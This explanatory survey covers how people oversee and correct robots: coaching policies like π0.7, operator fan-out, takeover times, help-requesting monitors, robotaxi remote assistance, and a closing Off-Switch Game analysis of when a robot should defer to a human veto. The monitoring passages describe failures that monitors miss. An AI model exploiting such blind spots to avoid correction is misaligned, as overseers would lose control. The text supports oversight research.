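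Three able-bodied people each took 20 walks in an exoskeleton called Atalante. The system chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, the wearer said whether they liked it more or less than the previous one. They compared only two walks at a time because people had trouble remembering more. The wearer could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and the system recorded the suggested length as better than the one just tried. These suggestions showed which way to change the step length, which a plain comparison doesn't, and they always sped up learning in simulations.

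Each wearer then tried three step lengths without knowing how the system had rated them. All three wearers ranked the lengths in the same order as the system, which would happen by luck 1 time in 216. However, the test was fairly easy because it included the lengths the system rated best and worst.

A gait has many settings besides step length, and six settings with ten values each give a million possible gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, made the search manageable by considering, in each round, only the gaits on a random line through the current favourite. Most of the six able-bodied people who tried this method preferred gaits that scored well on dynamic stability, in which the walker's own motion helps to keep them balanced. One person's choices better fitted static stability,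 in which the walker stays balanced even without that motion, so a reward function based on the average wearer would have suited that person badly.

Exoskeletons suit comparisons unusually well. The wearer feels the result directly, each trial is short, and engineers computed Atalante's library of gaits in advance to be stable. *ROIAL* (2020) also confines its search to gaits meant to be safe and comfortable. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), the system adjusts the assistance in real time as the wearer answers.

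But a wearer can judge only what they feel during the trial. A strap that will rub after an hour may feel comfortable for the first few steps. The wearers in the Atalante studies were also all able-bodied, though the machine is meant for people with impaired legs. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel little below the waist, and would have to judge a gait by balance, sight or how it jolts the upper body.

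## Can a person steer with step-by-step instructions?

Verbal coaching lets the operator say how to improve an attempt while there is still time to change the outcome, which comparing finished attempts does not. The policy produces the movement, so the operator only has to know what should happen next. They could still know this even when the robot moves better than they do.

Naming the next step is easier than describing the whole behaviour because the operator only has to respond to what has actually happened. Suppose a task has five steps, and each of the first four can end in three ways that call for different next steps. Instructions written in advance would need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 entries, while an operator who watches the attempt gives only five. The operator can also be brief, since "the other handle" is clear when the robot is holding one of two. Operators can even work out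 the task as they go. Someone who has never used a particular air fryer can have the robot open it and look inside before deciding where the food goes.

### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

π0.7, the model that folded shirts on unfamiliar arms about as well as experienced teleoperators, accepts instructions at two levels. One names the whole task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the other names the next step, such as "open the fridge door". Ai and colleagues divided recordings into segments and labelled each with a detailed description, so the model learned to connect short stretches of movement with words. During training they left out parts of the prompt at random, so the model can work with whichever parts it gets. When the robot runs, the next step can come from a person or from a second model.

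The company had not deliberately collected any robot data on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues report that when a person told the robot only to load the potato, it did just part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person told it, one step at a time, to take hold of the handle, open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer.

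The researchers coached π0.7 and two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, through loading an air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel. The earlier models did very poorly because they could not follow the instructions well enough, while π0.7 got much further on all three tasks. The scores for these tasks include credit for partial progress. Loading the fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so a robot that leaves the fryer open still scores 75 per cent. In tests on unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent on many familiar tasks.

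It is unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was to the model. A search of the training data turned up two episodes of a robot closing one and a clip from a public dataset. In that clip, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the potato task. This weakens the claim that the model worked out a new task by recombining skills. It matters less for judging whether coaching helped, because the uncoached robot had the same training data and still did not finish the task.

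### Earlier systems for spoken corrections

Coaching grew out of attempts to let people correct a robot in words while it moved. Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues combined language with a joystick in a system called LILAC, described in *No, to the Right* (2023). The joystick had only two axes, and the user's latest instruction determined how they moved the robot. When the user told the robot to put a book on a shelf, the stick moved the gripper in ways that suited that task. If the book arrived at the wrong angle, the user could say "tilt down a little bit", and the stick then controlled the tilt. Twelve people completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted only the first instruction.

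LILAC's users still had to steer with a joystick. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) removed it by training two policies. The upper policy produced an instruction every four seconds based on the scene, and the lower one turned the instruction into movement. A person could say "stop" and then give a correction, which temporarily replaced the upper policy's instruction. Live corrections raised success rates in packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and stage.

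The lower policy could follow these corrections because operators had recorded examples of them for each task. The data for packing the bag alone contained 1,200 different instructions. The main advance in π0.7 is that a person can coach it through tasks that have no such set of examples.

### Turning the coach's words into a policy

Correcting a robot with instructions saves little work if a person has to repeat the same ones every day. Shi and colleagues therefore retrained the upper policy on people's corrections and left the lower one unchanged. This is human-gated DAgger with sentences in place of movements. The upper policy then began to produce corrections without a person's help, such as an instruction to open the gripper wider before a second attempt at a grasp.

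Ai and colleagues did the same with the coaching record, training a high-level policy to choose the next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions given so far. On each of five tasks, including the three kitchen tasks above, the robot made roughly as much progress alone as it had with a live coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it these tasks. But the high-level policy imitates the human coach and relies on the same lower policy, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better than the human coach.

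It is also possible to train the lower policy so that it no longer needs a coach. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, did this in simulated kitchens, with a vision-language model in place of a human coach. Before each short burst of movement, the coach looked at the camera images and picked the next unfinished step from a prepared list. The researchers kept the successful attempts and replaced the coach's instructions in the record with the name of the whole task. The policy could then learn what comes next without being told. They tested the results on 18 long tasks in kitchens that the policy had not seen:

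| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original policy, alone | 47.4% |
| Original policy, with the coach speaking throughout | 41.9% |
| Retrained with more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Retrained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Retrained on coached successes | 56.8% |

The last figure rose to 59.3 per cent when the coach read a description of the scene instead of looking at images. It fell to 51.7 per cent when the researchers left the coach's step-by-step instructions in the record, so most of the benefit depended on replacing them.

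The second row shows that coaching can also do harm. With the coach, the policy completed 28.7 per cent of the attempts it had failed alone, or about 15 in every 100 attempts overall. But the total success rate fell by 5.5 points, so about 21 in every 100 attempts must have gone from success to failure. Some of these changes will be due to chance, but Tao and colleagues also found that the coach redirected attempts that were going well. The coach made an average of 43 choices per attempt. A person might do less damage by staying silent until the robot is stuck.

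*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a third way to keep a lesson. When a check shows that a step has failed, a person gives a correction, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system saves the correction in a skill file and rebuilds its policy from that file. The paper's user study is designed to test whether lessons from placing a cup upright also help with placing a box on a shelf.

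### Showing what words leave out

"Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle. Most people would struggle to describe the right angle and finger positions, but π0.7 can get such details from subgoal images. A second model generates these images from the instruction and the current camera views. They show how the scene should look to the main camera and each wrist camera when the step is complete. The main view shows where the door should end up, and the wrist views show how the gripper should meet the handle. The policy then generates movements intended to make the real scene match the images.

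The image model learned partly from web images and videos of people, so it can draw on examples of actions that no robot has performed. Ai and colleagues found that the pictures improved the robot's coached performance on the kitchen tasks. The pictures were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because its training data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. The pictures made little difference on simpler new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker.

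However, the image model determines the details in a picture, not the operator. If the operator wants the robot to hold a loose handle from below but says only "open the door", the picture may show a grip from above. The operator would have to notice this and say more.

Pointing gives whoever instructs a robot more control over the details of its movements. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained policies to follow positions in the camera image as well as words. A command can mark a place to grasp or a path for the gripper to follow, which helps when the policy doesn't know an object's name or when several objects look alike. The researchers used software to expand 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million such commands. Vision-language models issued the commands in the main experiments, but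 a person could give the same ones by clicking on a screen.

### When the robot cannot follow

A person coaching a robot can only call on skills that its policy already has. Telling it to tie a knot won't work if it can't handle string. Shi and colleagues found that many failures remained even when people corrected the robot live, and concluded that further progress would have to come from a better low-level policy.

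Having the separate skills may not be enough either. Tao and colleagues collected 500 situations in which a policy had stalled partway through a long task. The two policies they studied usually succeeded at single-step tasks, but 97 per cent of attempts to continue from a stall made no further progress within the time limit. Naming the correct next step made progress 4.6 times as likely. Rewording the original task had no clear effect, so the improvement came from specifying the next step. But the gain was only 10.5 percentage points, and roughly 87 per cent of attempts still failed with the correct instruction.

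Some policies barely use their instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6 per cent of simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from what it saw. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a robot will follow a coach's instructions. A better test is to ask for something it would not normally do. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, and it followed these instructions much better than its predecessors did.

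Even a policy that can follow instructions may be sensitive to their wording. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air fryer experiment whose success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after half an hour spent improving the explanation. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that some failures blamed on missing skills are caused by phrasing. Words can also be ambiguous. Some of LILAC's users meant "tilt" or "rotate" from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

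### Timing and force

Speech is too slow to prevent many accidents. A slice of bread that slips from a hand 80 centimetres above the floor lands in 0.4 seconds, before anyone can finish saying "tilt the hand back". When Shi and colleagues saved corrections for training, they included the two seconds before each one to allow for human reaction time. A coach can still prevent some accidents by speaking early. In the trail-mix task, people told the robot to adjust the scoop or the bag before it could pour nuts onto the table.

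A correct instruction may fail if it comes late, even when nothing has broken. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a test in which a robot began the wrong task and then received the right instruction. After three short batches of movement, a trained policy completed the corrected task only 7 per cent of the time, because it had not learned to start from the robot's new position. When the robot first retraced its movements, the success rate was 91 per cent. Retracing cannot undo changes such as spilled nuts, so it suits mistakes that have not yet changed much.

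Force is hard to convey in words because "a little harder" doesn't specify an amount. Systems that link words to movement often avoid the problem by leaving force out. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), for example, describes a rule that turns an operator's physical corrections into written commands, but the rule covers only changes in the gripper's position.

People can be more precise after the event. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watched a video of a failure and wrote one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turned the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added this adjustment to the policy's movements on later attempts. "Slightly" meant 30 to 50 per cent of the largest step the controller allowed, and "much" meant 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers chose these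 ranges by trial and error, and the ranges describe movement, not force.

After the researchers moved its base, a real robot arm picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts under each of two conditions. When they gave it a one-sentence correction for each group of ten attempts that had gone badly, it succeeded in all 30 under both conditions. The sentences took 40 to 80 seconds to write. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, watched failures in simulation and wrote the same kind of correction, but fixed none of them in up to ten tries. So the person's sense of how far and when to move seems to have mattered. But the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the study does not show how well ordinary users would do.

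These sentences and live coaching fix different problems. Kwon and colleagues found that in only about 22 per cent of the instructions that failed in simulation did the robot have the right target and plan but move too much or too little. In the rest, it misunderstood the request, picked the wrong object or abandoned the task partway through. Adjusting the movement cannot fix those failures, and the arm failed all 30 attempts at folding a shirt, with or without an adjustment. A live coach could at least say "the other bowl" or name the next fold.

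A fixed adjustment also depends on the robot making the same mistake at the same moment each time. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, the correction lasted just 0.2 seconds. When the researchers applied it to all 50 attempts, five of the nine that had failed now succeeded, but eight of the 41 that had succeeded now failed.

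## How much attention does oversight take, and are errors caught in time?

A person who coaches a robot through a task may speak only five times but has to watch the whole attempt. Shared control has the same limitation. In the SAPS study, it lowered workload scores on the real arm, but the operators still had to watch the screen throughout.

One person can oversee several robots only if they can safely look away from each one. Something may go wrong while the operator is looking away, and they then need time to notice and understand the problem before they can fix it.

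### How many robots can one person look after?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple estimate. A robot that nobody attends to usually does its job less and less well, for example because it reaches an obstacle and stops. Its neglect time is how long it stays above a minimum acceptable level of performance. Its interaction time is roughly how long the operator needs to get it going again. Together they give the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up:

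attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

The number of robots that one person can operate, called the fan-out, is 1 divided by this share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

A robot that runs unattended for five minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so one operator can handle six such robots (the fan-out). In direct teleoperation, the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is about 1.

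A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the robot needs more attention overall.

The formula also assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator attends to the robots one after another and never has to deal with a false alarm, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues explain in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010). Real robots can need help at the same time. If each of the six robots runs for an average of five minutes and then needs an average of one minute of help, and both times vary randomly according to the exponential distribution common in queueing theory,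 about 70 per cent of requests come while the operator is busy with another robot. The average wait is 1.4 minutes, and on average only four robots are working at any moment instead of five.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most. An operator looking through a robot's front camera cannot see what is beside or behind it, so they have to remember or look again each time they switch robots. If every additional robot adds 12 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out in the example drops from six to about four.

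An operator who checks the robots in a fixed order doesn't have to choose which one to help next, but a robot in serious trouble may have to wait its turn. Software can instead direct the operator to the robot that seems to need help most, much as a security system can show a guard the cameras with the most movement. But in a storm the guard will see a lot of waving trees, and a robot with a broken wheel may likewise keep coming to the top of the list when the operator would do better to abandon it.

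*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) accounts for trust by separating how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common models overestimated fan-out, and the overestimate grew with the gap between the operator's belief and the robot's ability. If a robot can work alone for five minutes but the operator believes it can manage only one, they will check it every minute, and the formula then gives a fan-out of two. If the operator believes it can manage ten minutes, they may leave it stuck for five.

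### Why rare failures are harder to handle

Fan-out counts every minute of an operator's attention as equally useful, whenever it is given. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft to argue that the operator's attention gets worse as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

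People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if it stops working, and people don't carefully check equipment that has worked well for a long time.

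Taking over also becomes harder. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched for months may control the plant like a novice. They may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are making the process swing.

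An operator who has only been watching also knows less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm may have only seconds to do so. Because takeovers usually happen when something is wrong, they require more skill than usual from a person who is likely to have less.

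The humanoid at the toaster shows how this could affect robots. Even operators who were used to taking over fumbled at the start. If the robot improved until it needed help only once a month, the operator who put on the motion-capture rig would be out of practice and would face an unusual problem that the robot had not learned to solve.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Making the automation fail more often to keep them alert would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training.

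### How long does a takeover take?

Most of the measurements come from cars that drive themselves under some conditions and then return control to the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

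*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis, covering 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The examples below come from different experiments that Zhang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues cite, so some of the differences will be due to the set-ups.

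| Situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Braking for an obvious red stop sign | 0.87 s |
| Light traffic, younger drivers with nothing else to do | 2.58 s |
| Heavy traffic, younger drivers with nothing else to do | 3.52 s |
| Heavy traffic, younger drivers talking on the phone | 3.66 s |
| Light traffic, older drivers who were reading | 4.33 s |
| A request with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s |

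Those drivers had a minute to take over, so they may not have needed the 20 seconds they used. Takeover time therefore depends on how urgent people think a situation is as well as how quickly they can respond. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the alert used sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road.

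Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In the heavy-traffic experiment without a phone call, the standard deviation of takeover times was 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times, 1 driver in 100 would need more than about 7 seconds, which is all the warning drivers get in many experiments. Martens and Zhang (2020) likewise note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times across the 129 studies.

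Drivers may also make their first input before they understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers understood the situation poorly after a 7-second warning. The studies they reviewed recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these warnings allow about 2.7 seconds for the takeover and another 6 as a margin. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 240 metres in that combined time. Much longer warnings can backfire because drivers may think the request is a false alarm.

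Nearly all these experiments took place in simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. They also tended to respond faster if they had already had one takeover in the same session. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year has neither advantage, so real takeovers after long periods without trouble could be slower. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the companies' averages were only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but these drivers were probably testing the cars and watching the road closely, so the averages are weak evidence of how fast someone who was reading would respond.

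### Systems that ask for help

A robot can ask for help instead of relying on someone to notice a problem. In Kelly and colleagues' method, the person decides when to take over. With ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely. It treats a situation as unfamiliar when several networks trained for the same task choose different actions, and it estimates the chance of failure with a learned value function. The operator sets a limit on how much help they are willing to give. With a limit of 10 per cent, for example, the system sets its thresholds so that about one in ten recent situations would have led to a request.

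Fleet-DAgger (2022) extends the idea to fleets with more robots than people. It ranks the robots by how much they need help and assigns people to those at the top. This makes the operator's choice easier but has the same weakness as the security cameras in a storm.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, describe a system in which a vision-language model watches the robots and calls the operator:

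1. Every 10 seconds, the model compares recent camera images with the starting scene and decides whether the robot needs help.
2. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, the operator finishes the task.
3. If something is out of place, such as a fallen tile, a separate recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to fix it, provided it has learned how.
4. The model checks the result. If the recovery fails or the robot has not learned one, the operator makes the repair.

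A display at each station is green while a policy is in control and red when it needs the operator. The operator's repairs become training data, as in other versions of DAgger.

On one task, in which the robot drew a mahjong tile and stood it at the end of a row, the operator had to take over in seven of the first eight attempts. After three further rounds of training, the operator took over in none of seven attempts. This is strong evidence of improvement, but with only seven attempts, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about one in three.

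In a later 14-minute session, one operator looked after four stations. The policy completed 22 of 31 attempts, and the operator was in control for 11 per cent of the total station time. That is about 6 of 56 minutes, or about 44 per cent of the session if the operator controlled one station at a time. The fan-out formula suggests that one operator could handle nine stations, but that would leave no time to reset scenes or work out what had gone wrong.

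The model is also slow to spot problems. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to answer, while the robot kept moving. With a check every 10 seconds, a failure could continue for nearly 10 seconds on average, and sometimes for about 15, before the system reacted. That is fast enough to respond to a tile that has already fallen over, but too slow to catch one that is about to fall.

### Agents that intervene in the operator's place

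During reinforcement learning, operators often step in because the robot is getting nowhere rather than because it is in danger. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built an agent to handle such cases. It uses a learned value, from 0 to 1, to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and it steps in when progress has been too slow for too long:

risk = (1 − value) × sum of recent shortfalls in progress.

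A shortfall is the expected gain in value at a step minus the actual gain. Older steps count for less. Suppose the agent expects a gain of 0.02 per step and the robot makes no progress for ten steps. Without the discount for older steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.2. The risk is 0.14 if the value is 0.3, but only 0.02 if the value is 0.9 and the task is nearly done. A brief pause to adjust a grip has little effect.

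When the risk is high enough, the agent searches its memory for an earlier attempt in which someone intervened in a similar situation. It finds a good position that the robot reached later in that attempt, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards a similar position.

Deng and colleagues added the agent to HIL-SERL, the method in which an operator corrects a robot while it practises, and tested both versions on five tasks with a real arm. With the agent, the share of steps under human control fell by 57 per cent. In the follow-up study *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more kinds of help to choose from. Each row below compares ordinary HIL-SERL with a version that has the agent.

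| Agent | Steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 34.3% → 14.6% | 81% → 88% |
| UniIntervene++ | 54.0% → 0.8% | 83.7% → 89.7% |

In both studies, human control fell substantially without a loss of performance. The first study's gain in success could easily be due to chance, because each version had only 100 test attempts. How much help a method needs also depends on the tasks and the operator. HIL-SERL needed much more help in the second study than in the first, although both studies came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of arm. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer within a study than between studies.

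The newer agent can leave the policy in control, guide the gripper back to a path from a successful demonstration, or run a program that carries out the task using estimates of where the objects are. It learns which option works best and is penalised for using either kind of help. At regular intervals it must also let the policy run without help for a while to test how much the policy has improved. When the robot learned to transfer a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

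The robot still needed help during training, but most of it came from the agent instead of a person. Averaged over the five tasks, one or the other was intervening in 56 per cent of training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the robot failed completely on both of the tasks they tested, so some of the operator's work has probably moved to whoever prepares that program. A person also remained available to take over for safety, and the study did not measure how much time they spent watching. The 0.8 per cent figure therefore shows how little the operator had to do by hand, but not whether they could stop watching the robot.

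### When the system does not ask

All these methods can miss a failure that the system does not recognise. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, an older automated method closed the gripper without catching the ring. It moved the arm back to the correct path but did not reopen the gripper, then carried out the rest of the transfer with the gripper empty. Without a person to take over, the attempt failed.

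Disagreement between networks is an unreliable warning of such mistakes because the networks may all have learned the same error, which is also why it could not expose the hand in front of the camera. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in UniIntervene, which may step in too early or too late if its value estimate does not reflect real progress.

A drop in requests for help is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts and asks for help in 90 of those failures. After more training, it fails in only 12 of 1,000 attempts and asks for help in four. Requests have dropped by 96 per cent, so to the operator the robot seems to have almost no problems left, but unreported failures have dropped only from ten to eight.

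Finding the other eight requires checking some attempts in which the robot did not ask. Because these failures are rare, an operator who checks attempts at random would need to look at nearly 300 to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing even one. The operator would also face the boredom that Bainbridge describes, so it may be better to spread the checks over many short sessions.

Lowering the threshold for asking would catch more failures but cause more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are false grows as the robot improves. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful attempts. If the robot fails in 1 attempt in 100, then 1,000 attempts will produce about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones. An operator who gets five false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them all.

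Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too large to control. This suggests that a robot hand should report when its grip has needed unusual force for the past minute, even if the object has not slipped yet. The system can give this warning without recognising that the attempt is going to fail.

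### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already oversee large fleets. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes less than two minutes of agent time on average, including time agents spend waiting for requests. Each agent covers fewer than 43 vehicles on the road at any given moment, since some of the fleet will be charging or parked.

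This ratio is possible because the agents do not drive. According to The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, they give advice only when the car requests it, and half of them work in the Philippines. The car can reject their advice, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains. An agent might suggest which side of an obstruction to pass, but the car continues to steer and watch for pedestrians, and it can still brake if the connection lags.

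Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. TechYes (2026) reports that Waymo's agents can prompt a vehicle to move at 2 miles an hour but do not control it directly. Tesla's staff sometimes drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this is a last resort that lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The speed of the connection matters much more when staff control the car directly.

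The staffing figures do not show how many errors the agents catch. A car that confidently misjudges a situation may never contact them. Useful figures would include how often cars contact agents, how long they wait for an answer and how often they fail to make contact when they should. Senator Markey's office (2026) put 14 questions to seven companies, covering how often remote staff intervene, connection delays and staff qualifications. The companies did not disclose the number of interventions, which Markey called "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and, according to his office, is working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators.

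An average ratio is also a poor guide to what happens when many cars need help at once. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across several cities and 5 per cent of Waymo's fleet requested help at the same time, 150 cars would be waiting for 70 agents. The fan-out formula doesn't account for failures that affect many cars together, and adding more cars doesn't make such failures less likely. A company can keep extra staff on call, but it still needs cars that can wait safely.

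### Which errors can wait?

A person can prevent lasting damage only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is permanent.

When a robot has simply stopped, the operator has a very long time to respond and can even come back from lunch before continuing. One person can therefore look after many such robots, and a missed request only reduces output. Supervising that many robots would be dangerous if each could injure someone within seconds.

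| Situation | Time available | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stalls without disturbing anything | Hours | An operator, when free |
| Tile falls over and the robot stops | Hours | A recovery policy or an operator |
| Car approaches the end of the road it can handle | About 5 to 15 seconds, with a warning | An alert driver, or the car stopping by itself |
| Fast fault in a nuclear reactor | A few seconds | Automatic shutdown |
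| Slice of bread slips from a robot's hand | Less than half a second | Automatic control of the grip |

Bainbridge makes a similar distinction. She argues that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

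Stopping does not make every error reversible. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a care robot cannot let go of someone it has half lifted out of bed. Such systems need a way to keep things stable until a person understands the problem. Bainbridge suggests that operators can sometimes gain this time by practising responses until they become automatic, but this works only for types of failure that somebody has foreseen.

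Asking before an irreversible action is often easier than correcting it afterwards. A robot that is about to pour a drink next to a laptop can hold the jug still while it waits for approval, so a slow answer delays the drink but doesn't damage the laptop. A designer can require approval for a list of such actions even when the policy's confidence is high, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the policy detecting its own mistakes. The list has to be short, though, because an operator who approves a hundred harmless actions a day will probably approve the harmful one too.

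## Which channels still work when the system outperforms the person?

Asking for approval before an irreversible action gives a slow operator time to answer, but the answer is only useful if the operator can tell a good action from a bad one. As systems improve, people will be unable to do this on more tasks. They will lose some of the four abilities (producing the behaviour, noticing errors in time, giving a direction and recognising the better result) before others. Which they lose first depends on whether the system becomes faster, more skilled or harder to understand.

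### Which ability runs out first?

As a system becomes more skilled, demonstrations are usually the first kind of operator input to stop being useful. π0.7 already folds shirts on an unfamiliar robot about as well as experienced teleoperators do on their first attempts. Once a system is better than the operator at a task, further demonstrations of that task mostly train it to reproduce the operator's limitations.

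The faster a system acts, the less time a person has to notice and correct its errors. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds to put bread in the toaster, and the operator needs three seconds to notice a mistake and respond. The operator can save many attempts. If the robot becomes five times as fast, each attempt ends in two seconds, before the operator can respond.

Giving a direction takes less skill than producing the behaviour, but at some point the operator's suggestions become worse than what the system would have done without them. The automatic coach in *CoachSI*, for example, spoiled more attempts than it rescued. In shared autonomy, an operator who steers less accurately than the policy can do similar damage with every input. This applies to directions about how to do the task. An operator who can no longer improve the robot's grip can still say which plate the toast should go on, because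 a robot can be good at grasping without knowing which plate the operator wants.

Recognising the better result is usually the last channel to fail, since people can judge a backflip without being able to do one. It fails when a bad result looks as good to them as a good one.

| Channel | What usually runs out first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Producing the behaviour | The system moves better than the operator can through the interface |
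| Corrective intervention | Noticing errors in time, or producing a better movement | The system is too fast, or its own movement is already better |
| Shared autonomy | Giving a direction | The operator's commands are less accurate than the policy's |
| Verbal coaching | Noticing errors in time, then giving a direction | Speech is slow, and advice can disrupt an attempt that is going well |
| Comparison afterwards | Recognising the better result | The flaws do not show in what the judge sees |

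### When is it worth asking the person?

A person who is worse than the system at a task may still know something useful about whether an action is a good idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this using a robot that is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the person. The robot can act immediately, without asking the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

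Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a robot that could not ask anyone should do nothing. If the person always allows good actions and vetoes bad ones, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they make the wrong decision at a rate *e*, then

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

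This is better than doing nothing as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 43 per cent, so when the robot is this unsure, it is worth asking even a person who is only a little better than a coin toss.

Now suppose the robot is more reliable and the action is good with probability 0.95. Acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only when *e* is below about 9.5 per cent.

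| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2.0% |

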